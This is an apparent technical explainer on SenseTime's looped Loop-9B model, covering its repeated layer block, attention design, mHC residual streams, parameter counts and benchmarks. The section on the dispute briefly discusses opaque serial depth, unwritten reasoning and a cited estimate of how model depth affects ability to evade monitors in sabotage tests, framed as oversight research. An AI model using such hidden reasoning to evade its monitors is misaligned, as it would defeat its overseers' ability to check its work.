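If each pass carried out one step of reasoning, a supervisor could in principle read off each step. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* with a simple puzzle. The model is given a set of points, each with an arrow to another point, and must name the point reached by following eight arrows from a given start. The researchers trained small models that ran a two-layer block six or eight times, using only the final answer as the training signal. After training, they applied the output head after every pass to see which point the model would have named.

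The model with eight passes moved one point per pass on some puzzles and two on others. The other model, which had only six passes for eight steps, moved at an irregular pace. Both stayed on the answer once they reached it, even when the researchers added more passes.

The weights are the same on every pass, so the difference must come from the numbers that enter the block. To show this, the team froze the model and trained a small linear layer to adjust those numbers just before one extra pass. One version, meant to advance the model by one step, raised the success rate from 48.2 to 99.6 percent. Another, meant to advance it by two steps in the same single pass, succeeded 98.2 percent of the time. Accuracy fell with repeated use, and by the third use in a row it was 56.3 percent for single steps and 23.6 percent for double steps.

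Much of this control worked through attention. The team copied only the attention shares from an adjusted run into an unadjusted one, leaving the value lists unchanged. This raised the small models' accuracy on single steps from 39.2 to 61.6 percent. After some light extra training, the team repeated the test on the larger Ouro, using a puzzle about a letter that passes from person to person. With eight handovers, Ouro answered none of 256 questions correctly without the adjustment, 251 with it, and 248 with only the attention shares copied at selected points in its fourth pass.

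These tasks are artificial, and the method shows what a loop can be made to do more clearly than what it does in ordinary use. But the results show that loops can't simply be read as numbered steps. They also suggest looking at attention shares, which show which tokens a pass draws on.

LoopVL offers a similar view for images, because each piece of an image keeps its position, which lets researchers map what the model attends to. Qian and colleagues saw attention shift markedly between loops, sometimes to parts of the picture that had mattered little before. When they stopped the model from updating its representation of the image in the second loop, accuracy fell on all four tests. A version trained under that restriction also did worse than the normal model, so the second loop seems to do useful visual processing of its own.

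### How the dispute applies to Loop-9B

The second pass increases Loop-9B's depth from 32 layers to 56, a factor of 1.75. Experiments with open-weight models suggest that each 1.3-fold increase in layers doubles the length of task a model can do without written reasoning. At that rate, Loop-9B could manage tasks about four times as long as an otherwise similar 32-layer model could. This estimate is probably too high because the rate comes from models with distinct layers. The researchers are also not very confident in the rate, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*. The post also cites a rough estimate that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors in one set of sabotage tests.

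The loop gives Loop-9B a depth of 56 layers, which is deep for a model with nine billion parameters but not for a language model in general. Large models with known designs tend to have between 50 and 100. SenseTime compares Loop-9B with an ordinary model, Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen3.5-27B, an earlier model of the same size and family, has 64 distinct layers, and Qwen3.8-27B is probably about as deep, so by this measure Loop-9B has less room for unwritten reasoning.

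Loop-9B still has a thinking mode that writes out its reasoning before the answer. A thousand-token chain of thought gives it a thousand forward passes, far more than the second run through 24 layers can replace. Anyone with the code could try a third run through those layers, but SenseTime trained the model for two, and Ouro got worse when it ran more loops than it was trained for.

The open release makes all this much easier to check than it is for Astra. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed that companies disclose their models' "opaque serial depth" and let outsiders verify it. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* explains that the measure, which comes from Google DeepMind, is a proxy for how much step-by-step reasoning a model can do without putting it into words. Researchers can work it out for Loop-9B from the published code.

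They can also record the state between the two passes. Commenters on the LessWrong post had tried this with other looped models and could often turn the intermediate state into readable tokens. One reported that in Ouro the predicted token stayed the same after every pass more than 95 percent of the time, so a monitor could concentrate on the few tokens that changed. But a changed token doesn't show why it changed, and single tokens are much less informative than a written argument. Ouro was also trained to give a usable prediction after each pass. Loop-9B always completes both passes, so the state after its first pass may be harder to read.

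## The preview, and how Loop-9B computes an answer

SenseTime announced an early version, SenseNova-Loop-9B-Preview, on 30 October 2026, 18 days before the official release. According to TechNode's *SenseTime open-sources 9-billion-parameter AI model that reuses layers for deeper processing* (2026), the company meant it for understanding documents, writing code and working with external tools. SenseTime published the weights, instructions for running the model and some guidance on training.

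The response was modest, and the preview's page on SenseNova's Hugging Face account has 165 likes and four discussion threads. SenseTime later wrote that the feedback was mostly about using the model, deploying it and getting other software to support it. Software support is an obstacle for a looped model because programs built for ordinary transformers run each layer only once.

The official version has the same architecture as the preview. In *SenseNova Loop-9B 正式版*, SenseTime says it further optimised the model for coding, data analysis and agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps using other software. The company also reports much higher scores than the preview's on several benchmarks. Both versions have the loop, so the improvement must come from the additional training or from differences in how SenseTime ran the tests.

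### One token through 56 layers

SenseTime's sample program asks Loop-9B, in Chinese, what 13 times 7 is. The software splits the question into tokens and adds markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends. The model computes the first token of its reply from the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, so this section follows that token.

SenseTime numbers the stored layers from 0 to 31. The token first goes through layers 0 to 3, which output h. It then goes twice through the loop block B, which consists of layers 4 to 27. The first pass turns h into B(h), and the second turns B(h) into B(B(h)). The result goes through layers 28 to 31 and then the output head, which gives a score to each of the 248,320 entries in the vocabulary.

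As a simplified example, suppose the 24 layers in B were replaced by "double the number and add one", and h were 3. The first pass would give 7, and the second pass, which starts from that 7, would give 15. Running B on the original 3 again would just give 7.

| Stage | Stored layers | Place in the sequence of 56 | Layers run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening layers | 0–3 | 0–3 | 4 |
| Loop block, first pass | 4–27 | 4–27 | 24 |
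| Loop block, second pass | 4–27 | 28–51 | 24 |
| Closing layers | 28–31 | 52–55 | 4 |

The total is 4 + 2 × 24 + 4 = 56.

On 20 November SenseTime released a small companion model that uses the same numbering. This draft model guesses several tokens ahead so that Loop-9B can check them together and generate text faster. Local Model Watch's *「SenseNova-Loop-9B-DFlash2」テキスト生成の推論を加速するドラフトモデル* (2026) lists the draft model's inputs from Loop-9B as the token's state after executed layers 3, 27, 51 and 54, plus the final state. If Loop-9B ran its 32 layers only once, it would have no executed layer 51. Executed layers 3, 27 and 51 are the last layers of the opening section, the first pass and the second pass, respectively. Executed layer 54 is stored layer 30, the second to last.

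In SenseTime's formula, the second pass receives only the output of the first. Two earlier designs supplied more: Huginn's core also received the prepared input on every pass, and the Universal Transformer added a signal for the step number. Loop-9B can probably work without these because its layers add to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so much of h should still be present when the second pass begins. Inside the loop block, the model also carries two residual streams per token instead of one, using manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC).

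The sample program always picks the highest-scoring token. Thinking mode is on, so the model writes a chain of thought before the answer, 91. If the reasoning and answer total 100 tokens, the model performs 5,600 layer runs in sequence, 2,400 of them in the second pass. The loop count is the same for every token, so a comma in the reasoning goes through as many layer runs as the last digit of the answer.

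### Three linear layers for every full one

Loop-9B's layers come in groups of four. The first three in each group use linear attention and the fourth uses full attention, which is how the toy transformer compared "hundred" with every earlier word.

Full attention takes a lot of computation in long texts, because every full-attention layer compares the token at position 500,000 with half a million keys. A linear-attention layer instead keeps a grid of numbers that summarises the text so far. For each new token, it updates the grid once and reads from it once, however long the text is.

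Suppose, for example, that keys and values have two numbers each, and the grid starts as two rows of two zeros. The first token has the key (1, 0) and the value (3, 1). The layer multiplies each number in the value by each number in the key, which gives the rows (3, 0) and (1, 0), and adds them to the grid. The second token has the key (0, 1) and the value (2, 5), which adds the rows (0, 2) and (0, 5). The grid now contains the rows (3, 2) and (1, 5).

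To read the grid, the layer multiplies each row by a query, number by number, and adds up the products. The query (1, 0) matches the first token's key and returns 3 and 1, which is exactly the first token's value. In symbols, with S for the grid, k for the key, v for the value and q for the query:

new S = old S + v × kᵀ

output = S × q

(The small T means that the key is written as a row, so that multiplying it by the value produces a grid.)

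When keys overlap, their values mix. A third token with the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value (10, 0) adds the rows (6, 8) and (0, 0), and the grid becomes (9, 10) and (1, 5). The query (1, 0) now returns 9 and 1, which is no longer the first token's value. A real layer has much larger grids, which can store more tokens without mixing their values, but no grid of fixed size can hold half a million values exactly.

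Newer versions of linear attention use the space better. One of them, Gated DeltaNet, first looks up what the grid already returns for the new key and then writes only a correction. It can also let old entries fade. SenseTime calls its layers linear attention but doesn't name a version.

Full attention keeps every key and value separately, so it can retrieve an order number from 300,000 tokens earlier without mixing it up with other order numbers. One such layer in every four is enough for the model to look up details exactly, and the other three need little compute. Loop-9B stores eight full-attention layers (numbers 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 31). Six of them are inside the loop block and run twice, so the model runs full attention 1 + 2 × 6 + 1 = 14 times per token and linear attention 42 times. At position 500,000, the 14 full-attention runs make about 7 million comparisons for each attention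 head (one of the parallel sets of queries inside a layer). If all 56 runs used full attention, they would make 28 million.

SenseTime aligned the loop block with group boundaries so that both passes have the same arrangement of attention. The 56 layers therefore form 14 complete groups. A loop over layers 4 to 26 would leave out the full-attention layer at the end of the last group. The model would then go from linear layers 24, 25 and 26 straight back to linear layers 4, 5 and 6, running six linear layers in a row without exact access to the earlier text.

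The alignment also gives layer 4 a similar kind of input in each pass, since layer 3 feeds it in the first and layer 27 in the second, and both are full-attention layers. SenseTime has not published a comparison with a loop that cuts through a group, so how much this helps is unknown.

### How a picture enters the decoder

The decoder works on lists of 4,096 numbers, so a picture must be converted into that form before it reaches layer 0. SenseTime calls Loop-9B a multimodal decoder, but the model's specification tables give no dimensions for the part that prepares images. Most models of this kind first run the picture through a separate network called an image encoder.

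In the usual design, the software cuts the picture into small squares called patches. The encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers, compares the patches with one another, and often merges neighbouring ones to save space. A final grid of weights converts each list to the decoder's width. A picture of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, cut into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, has 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches. Merging them in blocks of four leaves 1,024 lists, so the picture takes up as much of the context window as 1,024 tokens of text.

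The software inserts these lists among the word tokens where the user placed the picture, and the decoder treats both kinds of input alike. If someone attaches a chart and then asks which year had the highest sales, the tokens of the question can attend to the patches that show the bars. The picture also goes through the loop block twice, so the second pass can revise the first pass's result, as happened in LoopVL. The encoder runs once, before the decoder.

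### The dimensions, and what 14.6 billion counts

The model card, which Local Model Watch reproduces, gives the main dimensions.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Hidden size (numbers per token in a residual stream) | 4,096 |
| Feed-forward size | 12,288 |
| Vocabulary | 248,320 |
| Attention heads in a full-attention layer | 16 |
| KV heads in a full-attention layer | 4 |
| Stored layers / layers run | 32 / 56 |
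| Weight precision | 16 bits; 32 bits for the weights that control mHC |

With 16 attention heads, a layer can track 16 different relationships in the text at once. One head might connect a pronoun with the person it refers to while another finds the matching bracket in a line of code. In the simplest design, each head has its own keys and values. Loop-9B has only four sets, called KV heads, and four attention heads share each set, so the software stores a quarter as many keys and values as it would in the simplest design.

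The same dimensions make it possible to check SenseTime's figure of 14.6 billion inference-equivalent parameters. The token table has 248,320 × 4,096 weights, or about 1.02 billion, and a separate output head has the same number. Current models typically have three grids in each feed-forward part, one more than the toy transformer, and at Loop-9B's size these hold about 151 million weights. The attention part adds about 67 million in a linear layer and 59 million in a full one, assuming that Loop-9B builds them as Qwen3.5-9B does. (Qwen is Alibaba's family of models.)

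| Part | Weights in each | Stored | Total stored | Times run | Total counted per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-attention layers | 218 million | 24 | 5.24 billion | 42 | 9.17 billion |
| Full-attention layers | 210 million | 8 | 1.68 billion | 14 | 2.94 billion |
| Token table and output head | 1.02 billion | 2 | 2.03 billion | 2 | 2.03 billion |
| Sum | | | 8.95 billion | | 14.14 billion |

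By this count the 24 repeated layers hold about 5.2 billion weights. Subtracting SenseTime's stored total of nine billion parameters from its inference-equivalent total of 14.6 billion gives 5.6 billion. The gap between the two figures is probably due to rounding, because SenseTime gives the stored total only as "about nine billion". An image encoder of 0.4 to 0.5 billion parameters, a common size, would bring the stored total to about 9.4 billion and the inference-equivalent total to 14.6 billion, so SenseTime's figure is consistent with the architecture. Hugging Face labels the preview as a model of 10 billion parameters, which also suggests that the stored total is above nine billion.

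The figure is a reasonable measure of computation because nearly every weight is used in one multiplication per token each time its layer runs. It is slightly too high for generated text because the software looks up a row in the token table rather than multiplying by the whole table, and it doesn't run the image encoder for words. Leaving out both gives about 13.1 billion multiplications per token. Neither figure includes the comparisons inside full attention, which increase with the length of the text and can become a large part of the computation in very long documents.

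The 14.6B figure is a roughly accurate guide to the model's running cost, but it overstates how many facts the model can store, because the second pass reuses the same 5.2 billion parameters as the first. At the two bits per parameter that Zhu and colleagues measured in small models, a model with 56 distinct layers could store about 10 billion more bits of facts than Loop-9B.

### From scratch or from Qwen?

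SenseTime does not say in its account of the architecture whether it trained Loop-9B from scratch or converted an existing model. The baseline in one of its experiments is an "original" 9B model (原版 9B 模型), which it equates with the version that runs every layer once. The phrase could refer to a finished model that SenseTime started from, or to the design before SenseTime added the loop.

Loop-9B's dimensions suggest that it is based on Qwen3.5-9B. *HybridDiffusion 9B*, a text model based on Qwen3.5-9B, has the same vocabulary size as Loop-9B, 248,320. Both models also combine full attention with a form of linear attention, which in HybridDiffusion 9B is Gated DeltaNet. Two teams working separately would be unlikely to arrive at the same vocabulary size, because it depends on how each team built its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and on how many unused rows it added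 to reach a convenient number.

A 32-layer model with Loop-9B's published dimensions and Qwen3.5-9B's attention layers, but without the loop or mHC, has 8,953,803,264 parameters, exactly the number listed for *HybridDiffusion 9B*. Loop-9B's decoder therefore appears to have the same shape as Qwen3.5-9B's, with a loop and mHC added.

The shared shape doesn't prove that Loop-9B started from Qwen's weights, however. Qwen's design is public, so SenseTime could have used it and the tokenizer but trained its own weights from random numbers. Developers often do this because existing software already supports the design and they can focus on other work.

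Conversion would also have been fairly easy. SenseTime could have taken the 32 finished layers, added the mHC weights, made the middle 24 run twice and continued training. At first the second pass would probably have made the model worse, because layer 4 had only received the output of layer 3 and would now also receive the output of layer 27. Further training would have let the layers adapt. This would have kept all the original weights and the facts stored in them, unlike the conversion method in Relaxed Recursive Transformers, which merges layers to save memory.

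SenseTime's experiments make it somewhat more likely that Loop-9B was converted from a finished model. The company compared models with one to four passes, changing the number of passes in both training and use while keeping the training data the same. Training them all from scratch to a useful standard would take several full training runs, and the runs with more passes would need the most compute. Starting them all from one finished model would need far less. But that model could have been SenseTime's own, so the experiments don't show that it came from Alibaba.

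Anyone who downloads both models could test whether SenseTime continued training from Qwen's weights. If it did, the grids in layer 10 of Loop-9B, for example, should still closely resemble those in layer 10 of Qwen3.5-9B. Two models trained separately from random numbers have unrelated weights when compared position by position, even if the models behave alike. The shared design is well supported, but without such a comparison or a statement from SenseTime, it is only a plausible guess that the models share weights.

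The answer affects how much of Loop-9B's performance can be attributed to the loop. If SenseTime started from Qwen3.5-9B, much of Loop-9B's knowledge would come from Alibaba's training, and the model would be evidence that a developer can add a loop to a finished model and get good results. That would be interesting because Nanbeige LLM Lab found that training with the loop from the start worked significantly better. Researchers could also compare Loop-9B with Qwen3.5-9B to estimate the loop's effect, but only roughly, because Qwen3.5-9B lacks SenseTime's later training as well as the second pass.

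### The training data and stages

SenseTime trained Loop-9B on text, images, code and records of tool use. A tool-use record typically contains a request, the model's call to a program, the program's output and the model's next step. A model can learn from many such records when to run a search or code, and what to do after an error message.

TechNode reports that the preview's documented setup supports training examples of up to 262,144 tokens. SenseTime extended this to about 512,000 for the official version. Long examples matter because models trained only on short texts often do worse when they have to connect details that are far apart. They also suit agent tasks, in which the commands, outputs and corrections from a single job can fill hundreds of pages.

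In its announcement, SenseTime doesn't say how many tokens the model trained on, how much of each kind of material it used, or how much computing power the training took. The company also doesn't divide the training into stages or say whether it used reinforcement learning. It describes the work after the preview only as further optimisation for agent, coding and data-analysis tasks. SenseTime attributes the remaining weaknesses, such as unstable performance on long jobs, partly to the model's size and the limited development time.

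Without these details, it is hard to tell what the model learned from the extra training. If SenseTime added many tool-use records that resembled the benchmark tasks, agent scores could rise quickly while general reasoning stayed about the same. If it used reinforcement learning on a wide range of problems, the same scores might reflect a broader improvement. The weights alone don't show which happened, but tests on unfamiliar tasks could help.

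## Two residual streams: how the model carries information through the repeated layers

Loop-9B manages its two residual streams with mHC, a method from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which tested it in models without loops. Loop-9B uses mHC only inside the loop block. The other eight layers have a single stream, as in an ordinary transformer.

### Problems with a single stream

If every layer makes the numbers in the stream 5 percent larger, they are 3.2 times as large after one pass through the 24 layers of the loop block and 10.4 times as large after the second. Forty-eight distinct layers could cause the same growth, but training could adjust the later ones to counteract the earlier ones. Repeated layers use the same weights in both passes, so they may well repeat any error from the first pass in the second. Layers usually rescale their input to a standard size, which protects their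 own computation, but the stream itself keeps growing, so each new correction has a smaller relative effect.

The stream also has to hold both the original input and the model's revised version of it. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether later passes lose information about the input. They trained looped models with 730 million parameters that ran their 12 middle layers eight times. In one version, they fed the output of the opening layers back in before every pass, as Huginn does. This raised the score on BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, by 6.6 points and on a stricter version of HumanEval by 5.5, but lowered it on MATH500 by 3.6 and on GSM8K by 2.5. Later passes seem to lose some information about the prompt, but feeding it back in can interfere with calculation.

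The team also gave the model a second state and had the same layers update the two states alternately. Of ten scores, three rose and three fell by more than a point, including a 7.2-point drop on MATH500, so adding a second state doesn't help by itself. In Loop-9B, by contrast, each layer can draw on both streams at once, in learned proportions.

### Hyper-connections

In an ordinary transformer, the attention part and the feed-forward part of a layer each update the stream x in the same way:

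new x = x + F(x)

F stands for the part's computation. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, a paper from ByteDance, replaced the single stream with several and let the model learn how to connect them. With two streams, the equations are:

input to F = r₁x₁ + r₂x₂

new x₁ = m₁₁x₁ + m₁₂x₂ + w₁ × output of F

new x₂ = m₂₁x₁ + m₂₂x₂ + w₂ × output of F

The reading weights r set how much of each stream enters the computation, and the writing weights w set how much of the result each stream receives. The four numbers m form the mixing matrix, which moves information between the streams. These weights can be fixed after training, or the model can calculate them for each token from the current streams. F still works on one list of the normal width, so the extra computation is small. In a model with seven billion parameters, using four streams increased computation per token by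 less than 0.2 percent.

The ByteDance team trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model, on 500 billion tokens each. On one set of test texts, perplexity fell from 14.23 with the ordinary design to 14.11 with two streams and 13.83 with four. Eight streams were no better than four. A single stream with learned connections did slightly worse than the ordinary design, at 14.42, so the gain depends on having more than one stream. In a larger mixture-of-experts model, four streams made training 1.8 times as fast and raised the score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 41.8 to 47.8 percent. Gains on most of the other tests were much smaller.

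### DeepSeek's constraint

Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, found that hyper-connections became unstable in a model with 27 billion parameters. After about 12,000 training steps, the training error suddenly rose. The researchers traced the problem to the mixing matrices. Over many layers, the part of the signal that the streams carry forward is

M₄₈ × … × M₂ × M₁ × X

where X is the original set of streams and each M is one mixing matrix (here, 48 of them). In an ordinary transformer every M is simply one, so the product is one as well. Learned matrices can each amplify the signal a little, and the product can then become enormous. In DeepSeek's test, the largest amplification reached about 3,000.

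DeepSeek solved this by allowing only mixing matrices that have no negative numbers and whose rows and columns each add up to one. Mathematicians call such matrices doubly stochastic, and the set of them is the "manifold" in the method's name. Because the rows add up to one, each new stream is a weighted average of the old ones, so mixing can't produce a number larger than the largest it started with. Mixing also preserves the total across the streams, because the columns add up to one. The largest amplification fell to about 1.6.

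The table gives scores for three versions of the 27-billion-parameter model, the last two of which have four streams. DROP contains questions about a supplied passage, MATH contains competition problems, and TriviaQA tests factual recall.

| Test | Ordinary, one stream | Hyper-connections | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| DROP | 47.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| GSM8K | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
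| MATH | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| TriviaQA | 54.3 | 56.3 | 57.6 |

Most of the improvement came from adding streams. The constraint raised scores less and mainly kept training stable. With custom software, four streams lengthened training by 6.7 percent. DeepSeek has since used mHC in a released family of models, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

### A Sinkhorn example

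The rows and columns of the model's raw mixing matrix don't each add up to one, so mHC adjusts them with Sinkhorn normalisation. It first replaces each number x with e^x, which is always positive. Next, it divides each column by its sum, then each row by its sum, and repeats these two steps.

| Step | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2, 1 | 1, 3 |
| Divide columns by 3 and 4 | 0.67, 0.25 | 0.33, 0.75 |
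| Divide rows by 0.92 and 1.08 | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.31, 0.69 |
| Divide columns by 1.03 and 0.97 | 0.70, 0.28 | 0.30, 0.72 |
| Divide rows by 0.99 and 1.01 | 0.71, 0.29 | 0.29, 0.71 |

Normalising the columns changes the row sums and vice versa, but by less each time. After two rounds, the entries have settled, to two decimal places, at 0.71 on the diagonal and 0.29 off it.

Suppose the next mixing matrix has 0.9 on the diagonal and 0.1 off it. The first row of the product is then 0.9 × 0.71 + 0.1 × 0.29 = 0.668 and 0.9 × 0.29 + 0.1 × 0.71 = 0.332, which again add up to one. The rows add up to one for any two such matrices, because the second matrix takes averages of streams that are already averages. Neither matrix changes the total. The constraint suits repeated layers well because mixing can't amplify the signal, however many times the block runs.

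Loop-9B uses 20 rounds of Sinkhorn normalisation, each of which rescales four numbers. These rounds are separate from the two runs of the loop block, which each send the token through 24 layers. If each attention part and each feed-forward part has its own mixing matrix, as in DeepSeek's design, the two runs would need 96 matrices per token. Running 20 rounds on each matrix would take about 15,000 divisions, which is negligible beside the model's roughly 13 billion multiplications.

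*KromHC* (2026) points out that a finite number of rounds doesn't guarantee an exact result. Because mHC normalises the rows last, any remaining error is in the columns and can build up over many layers. This is why DeepSeek measured an amplification of 1.6 instead of one. *mHC-lite* (2026), by Yang and Gao, avoids the rounds by building the matrix as a weighted blend of all possible orderings of the streams. With two streams there are only two orders, unchanged and swapped, so a single number determines the whole matrix. SenseTime could have computed it directly, without 20 rounds.

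### One layer of Loop-9B

*SenseNova Loop-9B 正式版* describes how a layer inside the loop block reads from the two streams, performs its attention or feed-forward computation, and writes the result back, while a constrained matrix mixes the streams. As an example, suppose one of the 4,096 numbers in each stream is 6 in the first stream and 2 in the second.

With reading weights of 0.8 and 0.3, the attention part receives 0.8 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 5.4. Suppose it returns 1. The matrix from the Sinkhorn example turns the old values 6 and 2 into 4.84 and 3.16, which still add up to 8. With writing weights of 1.5 and 0.1, the layer adds 1.5 to the first stream and 0.1 to the second, so they end at 6.34 and 3.26. The feed-forward part then goes through the same steps with its own weights.

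In this example, the first stream takes up most of the new result, and the second changes less. One stream could in principle preserve the output of the opening layers while the other holds the revised version, but mixing makes the streams more alike. Sinkhorn normalisation stops them from exploding but doesn't prevent this convergence. Here, one mixing reduced the difference between the two values from 4 to 1.68, which is 42 percent of its original size. Five such mixings would leave only about 1 percent.

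To keep the streams distinct, the model has to learn matrices that barely mix them. If every diagonal entry were 0.99, 38 percent of an initial difference between the streams would remain after the 48 mixings of one pass, and 14 percent after both passes. In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026), Pengxiang Zhao and colleagues at Huawei found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash had learned matrices that leave its streams nearly unmixed. A typical attention or feed-forward part of that model effectively used only about two of the four streams, which makes SenseTime's choice of two look reasonable.

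SenseTime's announcement doesn't explain how the model goes from one stream to two and back. In the ByteDance design, the streams start as identical copies and the model adds them together at the end. The released code should show how Loop-9B creates and combines its streams, and whether it merges them between the two passes. If it does, the second pass can't receive the original input in a separate stream.

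Based on DeepSeek's formulas and Loop-9B's dimensions, the connections in the 24 layers need only about three million weights, or 0.03 percent of the model. SenseTime stores each of these weights in 32 bits instead of the usual 16, probably because small errors in the mixing would accumulate over so many layers.

### How much mHC contributes

SenseTime has not published a comparison of Loop-9B with and without mHC, so mHC's contribution to this model is unknown. The company compared one to four passes but doesn't say whether the one-pass baseline had two streams. If the baseline had only one, some of the improvement SenseTime attributes to looping may come from mHC.

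*Hyperloop Transformers* (Zeitoun, Torroba-Hennigen and Kim, 2026) provides the closest outside evidence. It added four streams to looped models that ran their middle layers three times. Perplexity fell from 14.85 to 14.40 in the smallest model, from 10.02 to 9.65 in the middle one and from 8.68 to 8.49 in the largest, which had about a billion parameters. The extra weights made up less than 0.2 percent of each model.

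Their design differs from Loop-9B's because it updates the streams once per pass, not in every layer, and gives each pass its own connection weights. The team tested several variations on the smallest model:

| Version of the smallest model | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Looped, one stream | 14.85 |
| Four streams, no mixing | 14.61 |
| Four streams, Sinkhorn mixing | 14.59 |
| Four streams, connections in every layer | 14.45 |
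| Two streams | 14.43 |
| Four streams, standard version | 14.40 |

Two streams were almost as good as four here, unlike in ByteDance's experiments. Sinkhorn mixing was barely better than no mixing. The standard version, which doesn't mix the streams but lets each one fade at its own rate, beat both. The benefit seems to come mainly from having several streams and choosing how to read from and write to them.

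Xie and colleagues at DeepSeek concluded that mixing mattered most, because it accounted for 0.022 of the total 0.027 reduction in training error. But they switched on mixing before the other connections, so their test doesn't show what reading and writing could have achieved alone. *GHC* (2026) calls the version without mixing "identity hyper-connections". This version has some support in industry. In a Hugging Face discussion post, *关于你的deepseek mHC可能不需要"m*, gl12b notes that the description of Tencent's Hy4-preview cites an article that ranks identity hyper-connections above mHC.

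A paper from November 2026 reached a similar result about the importance of residual connections without adding streams. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Loo-P beyond Language*, kept a single stream and changed only how strongly each correction counts:

new x = x + g × w × v × F(x)

The factor g shrinks as the number of passes or layers grows, so extra depth doesn't automatically mean larger changes. In a simplified calculation, 48 steps that each enlarge a signal by 1/48 make it grow 2.7-fold. With n steps that each enlarge it by 1/n, the growth never exceeds e, or about 2.72, however large n is. The factor w sets the balance between the two parts of a layer, and in the language models attention corrections counted twice as much as feed-forward ones. The factor v varies by pass. With four passes it was 1.46, 1.19, 0.81 and 0.54, so the first pass made the largest changes.

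The researchers chose these factors using small trial models, and the factors add no learned weights. In a looped language model with 106 million parameters, they lowered the prediction error from 2.614 to 2.568 (perplexity from 13.7 to 13.0), though an unlooped model of the same depth still did better. Loop-μP, an earlier method of scaling the corrections, reached an error of 2.589. The looped models with and without the factors had the same layers, loop and training data, so the result is good evidence that residual design matters in a looped model, at least at this small size.

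The best settings also depended on the task. For reconstructing 3D scenes from photographs, Xu and colleagues gave the last pass the most weight instead of the first, and this improved only slightly on a plain loop. The writing weights in mHC could make a similar adjustment in Loop-9B. If SenseTime follows DeepSeek's formulas, the model calculates these weights from the current streams, so the same layer can make a large correction in one pass and a small one in the other.

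## What the benchmarks show about the November release

SenseTime compared the official version of Loop-9B with the October preview and with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. The table shows the scores Local Model Watch copied from SenseTime's model card, the model's description page on Hugging Face. Scores are out of 100, and a dash means the site lists none.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Loop-9B | Preview | Qwen3.8-27B |
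|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | Office work across several applications | 36.67 | 14.33 | 36.67 |
| AIDABench | Data analysis | 65.31 | – | 65.01 |
| NL2Repo | Writing a whole software project | 41.36 | – | 44.60 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Computer work by typed commands | 59.55 | 40.45 | – |
| GAIA | Research questions | 69.90 | 37.86 | – |
| BIRD | Database queries | 72.34 | 71.38 | – |

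SenseTime measured the Loop-9B scores itself. As of early December 2026, no outside group appears to have published benchmark results for the model, and press coverage has repeated the company's figures.

### The tasks

The software company Zapier built AutomationBench from the kinds of work its customers try to automate. In one example from *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), a Zoom meeting overlaps with a calendar event. The model has to find the company's priority policy in a spreadsheet, use it to decide which meeting to keep, mark the other as rescheduled and post a summary with both ID numbers on Slack. The applications are simulated, and a program checks their data at the end. The model fails the whole task if one entry is wrong or if it takes an unwanted action, such as emailing everyone in the company.

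Much of the difficulty is finding the right commands among about 500 across 47 applications. When the developers added hints about which commands to use, even small models solved roughly 80 to 100 percent of the tasks.

AIDABench comes largely from SenseTime, which employs 25 of the 27 people who wrote the paper. *AIDABench* (Yang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) contains 603 tasks collected from people who work with data in fields such as finance and sales. The model has to produce a file, such as a spreadsheet without duplicate rows, in 43 percent of the tasks, answer a question about the data in 38 percent, and draw a chart in 19 percent. Some tasks involve as many as 14 files. The model writes and runs Python code for up to 20 rounds, and other AI models judge the results. These judges agreed with human experts more than 95 percent of the time on answers and spreadsheets, and more than 90 percent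 on charts.

NL2Repo gives the model an empty folder and a single document describing a software project and how its functions should work. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) explains that the model must plan and write the entire project from that document, whereas most earlier tests involved single functions or repairs to existing code.

In Terminal-Bench, the model operates a computer by typing commands. One published task is to set up a server that updates a web page whenever someone uploads new code. GAIA contains questions that take some research, such as how many people enrolled in a particular 2018 clinical trial on acne, according to a US government website. In BIRD, the model writes a query in the database language SQL to answer a question about a database, such as what the highest rate of free school meals is in a Californian county. The query counts as correct if it returns the same result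 as a reference query.

### How SenseTime ran the tests

An agent's score depends partly on its harness, the program that connects the model to its tools. Shepard and Salimans found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 9.6 percent on AutomationBench with the standard tools and 14.3 percent with only the tools each task required. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 1.2 percent without written reasoning and 7.6 percent with a lot of it.

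The text of *SenseNova Loop-9B 正式版* doesn't name a harness for the benchmarks. It mentions two agent programs, Codex and Hermes, but only for its demonstrations. It also doesn't state whether SenseTime tested Qwen3.8-27B itself or took the scores from Alibaba.

The scores do give some clues about the test sets. On three of the benchmarks, both of Loop-9B's published scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks in a well-known set:

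| Benchmark | Likely test set | Preview solved | Release solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | 600 public tasks | 86 | 220 |
| GAIA | 103 text-only questions | 39 | 72 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 tasks | 36 | 53 |

The match is exact to two decimal places in all six cases. This suggests that SenseTime didn't average several runs, because averages would rarely all come out as whole numbers of tasks.

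The choice of task set matters most for AutomationBench. Zapier bases its official leaderboard on a separate set of harder, private tasks. In April 2026 the best model on that leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.7 from the US company Anthropic, scored 9.9 percent. Loop-9B's 36.67 percent therefore doesn't mean it outperforms Opus 4.7.

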